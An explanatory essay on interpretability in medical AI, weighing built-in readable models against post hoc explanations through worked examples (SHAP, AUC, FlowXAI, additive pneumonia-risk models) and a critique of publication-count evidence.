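# Whether large deep-learning models make built-in interpretability futile, and what explanation medicine should ask for

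## The question and the terms it uses

In medical artificial intelligence, interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a predictive model does with a patient's data. Hospitals and researchers use such models to estimate risks and read scans, but many of the most capable ones are neural networks whose workings nobody can follow. Some researchers instead build models that people can read directly, while others keep the opaque model and apply a second method afterwards to explain individual outputs.

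Malinverno, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research*, surveyed this work and closed with a doubt about building readable models at all. They asked whether the success of large deep-learning models makes it "futile" to pursue "non-post hoc explainability", and added that it may be an "unreachable goal". The paragraphs before the question contain an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

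1. On many problems simple and complex models perform about equally well, and then the obvious choice is the one that people can understand more easily.
2. Foundation models broke this pattern. BERT and GPT-3, which process language, and DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, outclassed every transparent model by a wide margin.
3. So transparent models may never reach the same level, and the effort to build them may be wasted.

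Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. BERT, for example, learns by predicting words missing from sentences, and developers then adjust it for narrower jobs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a user can often adapt it with only a written description of the task. Nobody specifically trained it to do that or expected that it would. Bommasani and colleagues argue that such models are hard to understand because their power comes from abilities that emerge in training rather than ones engineers built in piece by piece.

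The first premise has some support. Malinverno and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison of classification methods by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, and they agree "to an extent" that the supposed loss of accuracy from interpretability is a myth. The second premise is true of language and pictures, but none of its three examples is a medical prediction. Estimating a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values is a much narrower problem, and the success of GPT-3 is weak evidence about it. A gap at one moment also doesn't support the conclusion without a reason to think the gap will last. Malinverno and colleagues leave the question open and take the growing number of publications as a sign that many groups still think it worth answering.

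### Unreachable or pointless

"Futile" can mean unreachable, because transparent models cannot match the accuracy of black boxes, or pointless, because transparency would not be worth having even if they could. These claims are independent. A hospital might have a readable model as accurate as any black box and gain nothing from reading it. It might also accept a slightly less accurate model because its doctors can anticipate its errors. Futility follows from unreachability only if any loss of accuracy outweighs all the benefits of transparency.

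Different evidence bears on each claim. Testing "unreachable" requires a fair comparison, in which both models get the same patients, the same information and similar effort, and are tested at a hospital new to both. A gap that persists under those conditions supports the claim, while a readable model that closes the gap refutes the claim for that task and leaves other tasks open. The need for similar effort is easy to overlook. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that most research considers only predictive performance, so people who build interpretable models are always catching up. Some of the gap may therefore reflect where researchers have put their effort.

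Accuracy figures have no bearing on whether built-in interpretability is "pointless". A doctor who catches an error because the model's workings were visible is evidence against that claim, as is a developer who finds a fault by reading the model. Experiments in which people decide no better with a readable model than with an opaque one would support it, as would cases in which ordinary testing of the outputs finds the same faults.

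Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives a different argument for a version of the futility claim. Too much information overwhelms readers, so a useful explanation can only be so long. As models grow, an explanation of fixed length must leave out more and becomes less faithful to the calculation it describes. Sarkar concludes that explanations may never keep up with model complexity, but that this is less serious than it seems because models can be useful before anyone can explain them. For instance, people rarely want explanations for recommendations or search suggestions.

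The argument about length applies to explanations of large models, not to a model small enough to read in full, so it leaves open whether a small model could do the job. By Sarkar's own account, the argument from usefulness does not extend to medicine, since the paper lists disease diagnosis among the uses where errors have serious consequences and explanation is key.

Opinion has shifted somewhat on whether built-in interpretability is achievable in large models. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write that transparent designs once lacked the power for complex language tasks but that recent ones can remain competitive at scale. That would undercut the second premise, that foundation models outclass every transparent model, in language tasks, where it looked strongest. However, the survey reports a drawback or an unsolved difficulty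 for each of the five design principles it describes, so the claim that transparent designs are competitive needs to be checked case by case.

### One patient, a tree and a chart

Imagine a woman of 72 who arrives at hospital with an oxygen saturation of 90 per cent. Her doctors want to know the chance that she will need intensive care within two days. (All the figures in this example are imaginary.) One model available to them is a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of tests until each reaches an end point with an estimate attached:

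- Saturation of 92 per cent or more: the risk is 5 per cent.
- Saturation below 92 per cent, age 65 or under: the risk is 20 per cent.
- Saturation below 92 per cent, age over 65: the risk is 40 per cent.

The three lines are the entire reason her estimate is 40 per cent. A doctor can also see that the estimate would have been 20 per cent at the age of 60, and that her heart rate plays no part. This is intrinsic, or ante-hoc, interpretability, which means that the developers build the model so that people can follow the calculation that produces its output. Gao and colleagues offer a test for it. The readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. The tree passes this test because moving the age limit from 65 to 75 lowers her estimate to 20 per cent.

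Now suppose that the hospital also has a neural network, which takes in hundreds of measurements and estimates her risk at 38 per cent. Its developers can print every weight and still not follow how the measurements became that number, so it is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, because publishing a model's code and weights would end it but would not make a black box in the narrower sense understandable.

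To explain the 38 per cent, the doctors need a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method. SHAP starts with a base value, the average prediction when none of the patient's features are known, and divides the difference between that value and the model's prediction for her among her features. In symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is the base value, and φ₁ to φ_M are the contributions of the M features.

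The contributions come from revealing the features one at a time and recording how the average prediction moves. Suppose that only saturation and age affect the network's estimate for this patient. The base value is 12 per cent. With her saturation alone known, the average prediction is 24 per cent; with her age alone known, it is 16 per cent; with both, 38 per cent. The credit each feature earns depends on which comes first, so SHAP takes the average over the possible orders:

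| Order | Credit to saturation (points) | Credit to age (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation first | 24 − 12 = 12 | 38 − 24 = 14 |
| Age first | 38 − 16 = 22 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17 | 9 |

The doctors' chart shows bars of +17 for saturation and +9 for age, and 12 + 17 + 9 = 38. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to share the credit that meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's credit never falls when a change in the model leaves its effect the same or larger. Exact calculation is hard when there are many features, so in practice software approximates the values, often by assuming that the features are independent.

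The chart is correct, but a doctor reading it cannot tell that, for this patient, age matters mainly in combination with low oxygen. Age added 4 points on its own and 14 once the low saturation was known, but the chart shows a single bar of +9. The tree shows its own version of this interaction explicitly.

Two other post hoc methods come up often. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple, readable model that approximates the black box on inputs close to a single case. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most influenced the output.

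### Faithfulness

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation model could therefore reproduce most of its predictions with the rule that black people will be arrested again. That explanation would be false despite matching the predictions, because the original model never sees race. Saliency maps have a different weakness because they show where the evidence lies but not what the network did with it. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

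Rudin concludes that any post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This goes a little too far, since an explanation can be partial without being false. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of counterfactuals, which describe how the output would change if the input were different. Anyone can check the statement "With a saturation of 95 per cent, the network would have put her risk at 9 per cent" by running the network again. It describes only one change for one patient, but it describes that change correctly.

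In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) propose dropping the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness, which may set an unrealistic standard, and treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. That seems more practical for medicine, where a doctor needs to know how far to rely on an explanation. Models with a readable design need the same scrutiny. Madsen and colleagues describe the case of attention, a component that computes a weighted sum of a network's internal signals. Researchers used the weights to judge which words mattered, but another network had already mixed information from different words into those signals, so a large weight did not necessarily indicate an important word.

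### Telling whether one model matches another

Medical researchers usually judge whether a readable model matches a black box by comparing their AUCs (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the measure through pairs of patients, one who had the condition and one who did not. The AUC is the share of all such pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the condition.

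Suppose the network has scored five patients. Two, with estimates of 38 and 18 per cent, went on to need intensive care. The other three, with estimates of 25, 9 and 4 per cent, did not. Pairing each patient who needed intensive care with each who did not gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. A pair is correct if the patient who needed intensive care has the higher estimate. The estimate of 38 is higher than 25, 9 and 4, which gives three correct pairs. The estimate of 18 is higher than 9 and 4 but lower than 25, which gives two more. Five correct pairs out of six is an AUC of 0.83. A model that cannot tell the groups apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0.

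The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If all five were divided by 100, the woman's 38 per cent would become 0.38 per cent, but the AUC would still be 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. If its probabilities were divided by 100, using it would steer even women at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery, yet its AUC would be the same. They therefore ask researchers to report calibration as well (whether about 20 in 100 patients with an estimate of 20 per cent have the condition), along with a measure of clinical usefulness. No AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, and two models with equal AUCs may differ in ways that matter to patients.

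Where the test patients come from matters as much as the measure. External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital or cohort that played no part in its training. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of various sizes from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and built models to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. When they tested the models on the data used to build them, rather than on new patients, the AUCs of those from small samples ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on the full data.

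A model's performance tends to drop further at a new hospital. In the review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in external cohorts, and over two-thirds of the studies had no external test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that performance varies with place and time, so even a good result at one outside hospital may not hold at another or in later years. A small lead for a black box is therefore weak evidence that built-in interpretability is futile. If a black box beats an interpretable model by 0.03 in AUC at the hospital that supplied the training data, that lead is smaller than the falls in the kidney review, and the ranking could change with new patients.

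### A tree too deep to read

Sokol and Vogt object that the line between intrinsic interpretability and post hoc explanation is vague, because whether a model is readable depends on who is reading it. Their main example is a decision tree that has grown too large. The tree above has three end points, but a full tree that puts every patient through twenty successive tests has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Every test is visible, but nobody can take in the whole tree. Malinverno and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how to decide whether a model is interpretable.

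A doctor could still follow the twenty tests that applied to one patient, or a program could extract a short rule from them. The rule would describe the tree accurately, but it would by definition be a post hoc explanation, because a separate method produced it after training. The same tree can therefore count as an example of built-in interpretability or of post hoc explanation, depending on whether a doctor reads it directly or a program extracts a rule from it.

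Even a small model can be hard to understand. A linear model with a few terms involves only easy arithmetic, but a reader learns nothing from that arithmetic if the inputs are embeddings (lists of numbers computed by another network, with no meaning to a person). Readers can also misinterpret a model. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the feature in the first test as the most important, though it may not be. Sokol and Vogt still consider intrinsic interpretability best suited to healthcare, and they want designers to ask to whom a model is explainable and in what situation.

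Madsen and colleagues add that many models labelled "interpretable" are only partly so. One design answers a question by assembling a short, readable program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest", but each step is a neural network that nobody can read, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. Gao and colleagues count some hybrid designs as intrinsic in which information can bypass the readable components through a side channel that preserves performance. Reading every named component of such a model reveals some of the calculation, but the reader cannot be sure how much.

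The word "interpretable" is therefore too imprecise to settle much on its own. It is better to say which part of a model people can read, and which people can read it. Any clinician can read the small tree's whole calculation. For the tree with a million end points, the readable part is one patient's path, which a clinician can follow with some effort. Nobody can read any part of the neural network's calculation. Clinicians can read its SHAP chart, provided they know that a bar of +9 may stand for an effect of 4 in one setting and 14 in another.

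## What the growth of research on explainable medical AI shows

Malinverno and colleagues cite the growth in publications they found in their own survey of biomedical research as evidence against the futility claim. How much we can learn from that growth about transparent models depends on which papers they counted and why people wrote them.

### The survey

Malinverno and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, for papers dated between 1 January 2010, when deep learning was starting to attract wide attention, and 3 November 2022. They set no limits on language, region or type of publication. To qualify, a paper had to contain biomedical terms from a prepared list in its title or abstract, concern AI, and deal with either explainability or causal analysis (the study of how changing a cause would change an outcome). The researchers used software to make a first selection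 and then reviewed abstracts by hand, which left 1,276 eligible papers.

Of these, 261 appeared before 1 March 2020, their date for the outbreak of COVID-19, and 1,017 appeared after it. The rate rose from about 2 papers a month in the first ten years to about 32 a month afterwards. A change-point analysis, which looks for the moment when a trend shifts, dated the acceleration to October 2020. They estimated that the field was about 25 months ahead of its earlier trend. Explainable AI also made up a growing share of all biomedical AI papers, so the general growth of AI research does not fully explain the rise.

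The paper's totals don't agree. The counts before and after the outbreak add up to 1,278, a breakdown by the papers' connection to COVID-19 adds up to 1,275, and the abstract mentions 1,603 papers labelled by hand. The largest figure may include papers that the researchers later excluded. The difference between the other two is too small to matter.

The role of the pandemic is less certain than the rise itself. Malinverno and colleagues speculate that the poor record of AI tools against COVID-19 made researchers want to know how their models worked. But about 90 per cent of the papers did not mention the pandemic in their titles or abstracts, and only 37 papers gave it as a reason for the research. Malinverno and colleagues take this as support for their view that the pandemic stimulated interest well beyond COVID-19 itself. The figures fit at least as well with the pandemic having had little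 to do with the rise. They acknowledge that to make a causal claim, they would have to compare the rise with trends in many other research topics.

### What the total contains

Whether built-in interpretability is futile is a question about models that people can read directly, but the survey's total also includes causal studies and post hoc explanations of black-box models. A paper that trains a neural network and adds a SHAP chart counts the same as one that builds a small decision tree. The total could have risen just as fast if every group had abandoned transparent models for SHAP in 2020.

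The types of study suggest that much of the work was closer to the SHAP chart. Half of the papers (642) applied or evaluated existing explanation methods, while 214 introduced new methods or adapted old ones to a new setting. The rest were discussions, reviews, datasets and software. Malinverno and colleagues had expected this, having hypothesized that researchers mainly wanted to apply available techniques to their black boxes. Some of the 642 papers may have used transparent methods rather than post hoc ones, since existing methods include both. However, the survey describes post hoc explanation of existing models as one of the field's most prominent directions, and SHAP appeared frequently.

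Among the ten papers with the highest average citations, six developed inherently interpretable models and four presented post hoc methods. This is weaker evidence of interest in built-in interpretability than it seems, because at least one of the six models is not readable.

That model is VEST, which Carter, Douville and colleagues designed to find the rare mutations most likely to cause disease (*Identifying Mendelian disease genes with the Variant Effect Scoring Tool*, 2013). They trained it on about 45,000 known disease mutations and about 45,000 common variants that they presumed harmless. *Insights on variant analysis in silico tools for pathogenicity prediction* describes VEST as a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It has 1,000 trees and uses 86 features. A reader could follow one tree but would need to follow all 1,000 to understand a prediction,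 so VEST is a black box in the sense used here. Another of the six papers has "deep learning" in its title, which is a reason to check whether its model has a readable design.

Citations are also a poor measure of interest in transparency. VEST had an AUC of 0.91 in tests where two popular tools had 0.86 and 0.84, and researchers may well cite it because it performs well. The most cited paper, by Lundberg and colleagues, was about post hoc explanation of tree-based models and received over 60 citations a month.

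### Belief, funding and convenience

Even if the survey had counted only transparent models and found the same growth, that would be only indirect evidence that the models were worth building. Researchers may publish on a subject because they believe in it, but also because a funder is paying for it, a regulator is likely to demand it, or the work is easy.

Malinverno and colleagues mention a research programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a European Commission white paper, and growing legal demands for explanation. They also suggest that post hoc methods are popular because researchers can apply them to many kinds of model with little extra effort. A group with a finished neural network can add a SHAP chart and call the result explainable, even if no doctor will use the chart.

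A rise in publications supports the claim that the work is valuable only if the rise would have been less likely had the work been worthless. For example, someone might start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that built-in interpretability is worth pursuing. They might also think that rapid growth had a 90 per cent chance of happening if it is worth pursuing and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't, because funding and convenience would have produced most of the papers anyway. After learning of the growth, they should raise their estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the estimate would change very little whenever the growth was almost as likely either way.

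Researchers' beliefs are some evidence, since people who work with these models every day may know things outsiders don't. They would be stronger evidence if researchers had usually tested their explanations on the people meant to use them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looked for such tests across all fields, not only medicine. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Only 128 had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

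That figure is probably too low. A paper would count as untested if it tested its method on people but used none of the chosen phrases in its title or abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated their methods with users. The true share may therefore be well above 0.7 per cent, but even if it were one in five, most of the claims would be untested.

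Some of the papers on transparent models that Suh and colleagues marked as untested said their method needed no experiment because it was explainable by design. This assumes that people who can see how a model works will understand it correctly, but the study in which people misread a drawing of a decision tree suggests otherwise.

### Counts that separate the two approaches

Unlike the PubMed survey, recent reviews of narrower fields count readable models separately. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024, 200 of them in 2024. Post hoc methods were the only form of explanation in 305 studies (82.2 per cent), while 21 (5.7 per cent) used intrinsically interpretable models and 45 (12.1 per cent) combined the two. Most of the growth in this field has therefore been in post hoc explanation. Fotopoulos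 and colleagues attribute this largely to how easily researchers can apply these methods to many kinds of model. Nearly half of the studies (178) reported no validation of their explanations.

Readable models are much more common where the data come from patient records. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, 62 of 98 models were black boxes and 36 were not. Of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 61 used some explanation method, and 23 of those used inherently interpretable models such as logistic regression or decision trees. A further 11 studies used such models without presenting them as explainable. A search for words like "explainable" could easily miss those 11, because a team that fits a logistic regression may see no reason to mention that people can read it. The PubMed survey may have undercounted transparent models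 for the same reason.

Explanations of any kind are rare in some fields. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, only 16 of 169 studies reported an explainability method. Explanations are more common in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that most of these explanations ranked features by their importance across all patients. Few of the studies connected an explanation to a treatment decision, so a doctor would learn that lactate and age matter in general but not how to treat a particular patient.

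The counts also depend on what reviewers mean by "intrinsic". *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* covers systems in which several AI agents work on a case together, and it classes their explanations as mostly intrinsic because the agents write out their reasoning. That is a looser standard than being able to read the calculation itself, since the written reasoning may not reflect that calculation. Such differences make reviews hard to compare. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers only explanations tested with users, 51 papers used post hoc methods and 23 used the model itself as the source of the explanation, a ratio of about two to one, compared with almost fifteen to one in cancer imaging. Teams that involve users may be more inclined to build readable models, or the two reviews may have defined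 "intrinsic" differently.

The number of papers is a poor guide to how well interpretable models work, so the low share of cancer-imaging papers on built-in interpretability is not evidence that it is futile there. Post hoc methods may be more common because they are more convenient.

### FlowXAI

The research has produced systems such as FlowXAI, which diagnoses B-cell non-Hodgkin lymphomas, cancers of a type of white blood cell. Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues built it to give doctors both a diagnosis and the rules behind it (*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*, 2026).

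FlowXAI works on flow cytometry data. A laboratory mixes a blood sample with antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and stick to particular proteins, or markers, on the cells. *Flow cytometry datasets consisting of peripheral blood and bone marrow samples* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the cells then pass one by one through a laser beam while an instrument records their light signals. Specialists usually examine the results on a series of plots, each showing two markers, and pick out groups of cells that look abnormal.

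The main dataset contained 19,493 blood samples from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, about 45 per cent from people with lymphoma and the rest from normal controls. Each sample had three tubes with different antibodies, with 50,000 events recorded per tube. Each event is roughly one cell.

The program first checks the quality of the sample. For every pair of measurements, it divides the plot into nine rectangles and records the share of cells in each. Eleven measurements give 55 pairs, and so 495 shares. The program compares these with a typical profile and averages the differences into a "strangeness" score. It flags samples with unusual scores for expert review, and the developers can leave these samples out of the training data. Specialists inspected 100 flagged samples and found that 96 had technical or biological alterations that would interfere with a reliable diagnosis. However, the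 score cannot distinguish a spoiled sample from a rare form of the disease, so excluding strange samples may leave the system with too few examples of unusual lymphomas.

FlowXAI makes the diagnosis in stages, first separating normal samples from lymphoma. If it finds lymphoma, it assigns the sample to one of three groups: chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and its close relatives, hairy cell leukaemia, or everything else. It then divides the third group into four common types, but does not try to name the rarest ones. At each stage, it applies a different set of rules to each tube. Each rule uses cut-offs on markers, for example to pick out cells with a lot of one protein and little of another. A decision tree combines the results, and a doctor can look up which groups of cells led to the diagnosis.

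Finally, FlowXAI gives each diagnosis a confidence label, which is "confident" if the sets of rules agree completely, "probable" if they mostly agree and "challenging" if they don't.

#### The comparison with a neural network

Thrun and colleagues compared FlowXAI with a neural network that Zhao and colleagues published in 2020. *How artificial intelligence might disrupt diagnostics in hematology in the near future* outlines the network's design. One algorithm turns the light signals into maps, and a deep network of the kind used for images classifies the maps.

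The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 100 per cent for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. It is useful when some diseases are much rarer than others. If 99 of 100 people are healthy, a program that calls everybody healthy has an accuracy of 99 per cent but an MCC of 0.

The network's MCC was 83 per cent. FlowXAI's was 81.8 per cent at the most detailed stage, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test samples. The paper also gives a figure of 85.1 per cent for FlowXAI, but that covers only the 89 per cent of samples that it rated confident or probable. The network had no way to set aside difficult cases, and its score would probably also have improved if its least certain predictions had been left out. On all the samples, FlowXAI was about one point behind, a gap too small to mean much, particularly as the network's figure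 comes from a single test set.

FlowXAI had 15,594 training samples in that comparison, not far short of the network's 18,274. The claim that it needs far less data comes from a separate experiment with 512 training samples, all of which had passed the quality check. Thrun and colleagues describe the saving as about two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, but 18,274 divided by 512 is about 36. The results for both versions were as follows:

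| FlowXAI's rating | Share of test samples, full training | MCC, full training | Share of test samples, 512 training samples | MCC, 512 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 52–73% | 90% | 49% | 87% |
| Probable | 20–35% | 77% | 30% | 62% |
| Challenging | 7–12% | 60% | 21% | 23% |

The small version beat the network's 83 per cent only on the half of the samples that it rated confident. On the fifth that it rated challenging, it did little better than guessing. It might still be useful to a hospital with few samples, where staff could accept the confident diagnoses and send the others to a specialist. The ratings do track accuracy, since with full training 94.3 per cent of confident diagnoses were correct, compared with 79.5 per cent of challenging ones. But this benefit does not depend on readable rules, because developers can also add a confidence rating to a black box.

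For this task, the results count against the claim that transparent models cannot match black boxes, and they suggest why the gap is so small. Two conventional methods, a random forest and a form of regression, each reached an MCC of about 79 per cent using a single tube. Some lymphomas were hard to tell apart even when FlowXAI was trained on equal numbers of samples of each type. Thrun and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how much information the chosen antibodies provide about each disease. If they are right, better antibodies would help more than a more complex model, which could extract little more from the same measurements.

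#### The second hospital and the limits of the study

The researchers also tried FlowXAI on 638 samples from Marburg, where the laboratory used different antibodies and two tubes instead of three. In each of 100 trials, they trained it again on 200 Marburg samples and tested it on others from the same centre. This shows that the method can work in a second laboratory, but it is not external validation, because they did not test the system trained in Munich on the Marburg samples.

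In the Marburg tests on typical samples, FlowXAI was 99 per cent accurate at telling lymphoma from normal blood in the cases it rated confident (57 per cent of the total), 89 per cent accurate in those it rated probable (31 per cent), and 69 per cent accurate in the rest (12 per cent). That works out at about 92 per cent overall. These figures cover only the first stage, which is easier than naming the type of lymphoma.

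All the samples came from past patients, so nobody yet knows how FlowXAI would affect a diagnosis in progress. The paper includes worked examples of correct and incorrect diagnoses, along with rules that readers can inspect, but no experiment on whether the rules help doctors do better. Thrun and colleagues say the system still needs a prospective trial in routine diagnosis and a test of one fixed model on new patients at a centre that uses the same or closely matched antibodies.

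## Additive models and black boxes in predicting risk from patient records

Many clinical predictions start from a table with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, such as age, heart rate or a laboratory value. Readable models are most likely to work well on this kind of data. A well-known argument for using them comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia.

### The pneumonia project

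*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. On another dataset, the network's lead was about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

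Their reason came from another system in the same project, which expressed its predictions as readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This contradicts medical knowledge, but it accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their risk.

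The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, although nobody demonstrated it. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

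Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma was associated with survival in both groups, and a model that used the pattern would probably have scored slightly better than one that ignored it. People found this dangerous fault by reading a model, which is good evidence against the claim that built-in interpretability is pointless. It is weaker evidence against black boxes in general, because a developer could have tested the network for the same fault by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a sample of patients and checking whether its risk estimates fell. The same test would have worked for every other yes-or-no variable. The readable rules, though, made the fault obvious to people who had no particular reason to look for it.

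### Adding up a patient's risk

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalised additive model. This kind of model has a separate curve for each variable. To estimate a patient's risk, it reads off the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also allowed some terms that depend on two variables at once:

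g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the probability of death, p, and g converts it into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of variables, which can be viewed as a heat map. The software builds the curves from many small decision trees. It fits the single-variable curves first, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia data had 46 variables and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. The final model used all 46 variables and 10 of the pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a later version of the same design.

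Consider an invented patient whose age and rapid breathing both raise her risk, with no contribution from any pair:

| Term | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 |
| Age | +0.9 |
| Breathing rate | +0.5 |
| Total | −1.6 |

A total of −1.6 corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or 16.8 per cent. If she also has asthma and the asthma term is −0.5, the total becomes −2.1 and the risk falls to 10.9 per cent.

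A clinician who reviews the model before anyone uses it can scroll through its graphs, where a higher line always means higher risk. The asthma graph drops below zero for patients with asthma, which a clinician would not expect. The clinician can remove the term by setting it to zero, which brings this patient's risk back to 16.8 per cent. The software centres each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. The clinician could instead redraw the term to give +0.3 for asthma, which would make the total −1.3 and the risk 21.4 per cent.

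The clinician cannot determine from the records whether +0.3 is right. Most of the asthmatics in them received intensive care, so the records contain little information about what happens to asthmatics who don't. Setting the term to zero is also a judgement, because it assumes that asthma makes no difference.

Removing a term from a finished model is also different from deleting the column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining changes the curves for correlated variables. Without an asthma column, the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease might pick up some of the same misleading pattern. The same could happen in a neural network retrained without the column, but it would be harder to notice.

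### Other surprises in the graphs

The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the rule-based system had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's summary of a talk on the work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also includes heart disease.

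Other graphs revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate graph showed high risk at very low and very high rates but no variation between 40 and 120. The researchers found that the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Normal or unmeasured rates appeared as 0, the entry for 91 per cent of patients. The age graph showed a small jump in risk at 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and another at 86, which might reflect how doctors treat very old patients or might be an accident of the fit. It also showed risk falling after the age of 100, probably because there were so few patients that old.

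Caruana (2022) points out that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. The unedited pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under existing care. It needs to be corrected before doctors use it to decide on treatment, because their decision would change the care that the prediction is based on.

The method depends on what the reader already knows. The asthma term stood out because doctors know asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, but a misleading curve that agreed with their expectations could easily go unnoticed. The graphs accurately show how the model uses each variable, not how the variable affects the body. Caruana and colleagues say they could not yet tell which details in the graphs came from overfitting, correlations between variables or real effects.

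### How accurate the additive models were

Caruana and colleagues compared models on the pneumonia data and on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The black boxes were random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
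| Additive model, single variables only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table leaves out the 1990s neural network, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02. That would put its AUC at roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model's. So the additive model with pairs matched the best black box on both problems. In the pneumonia data, some of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01.

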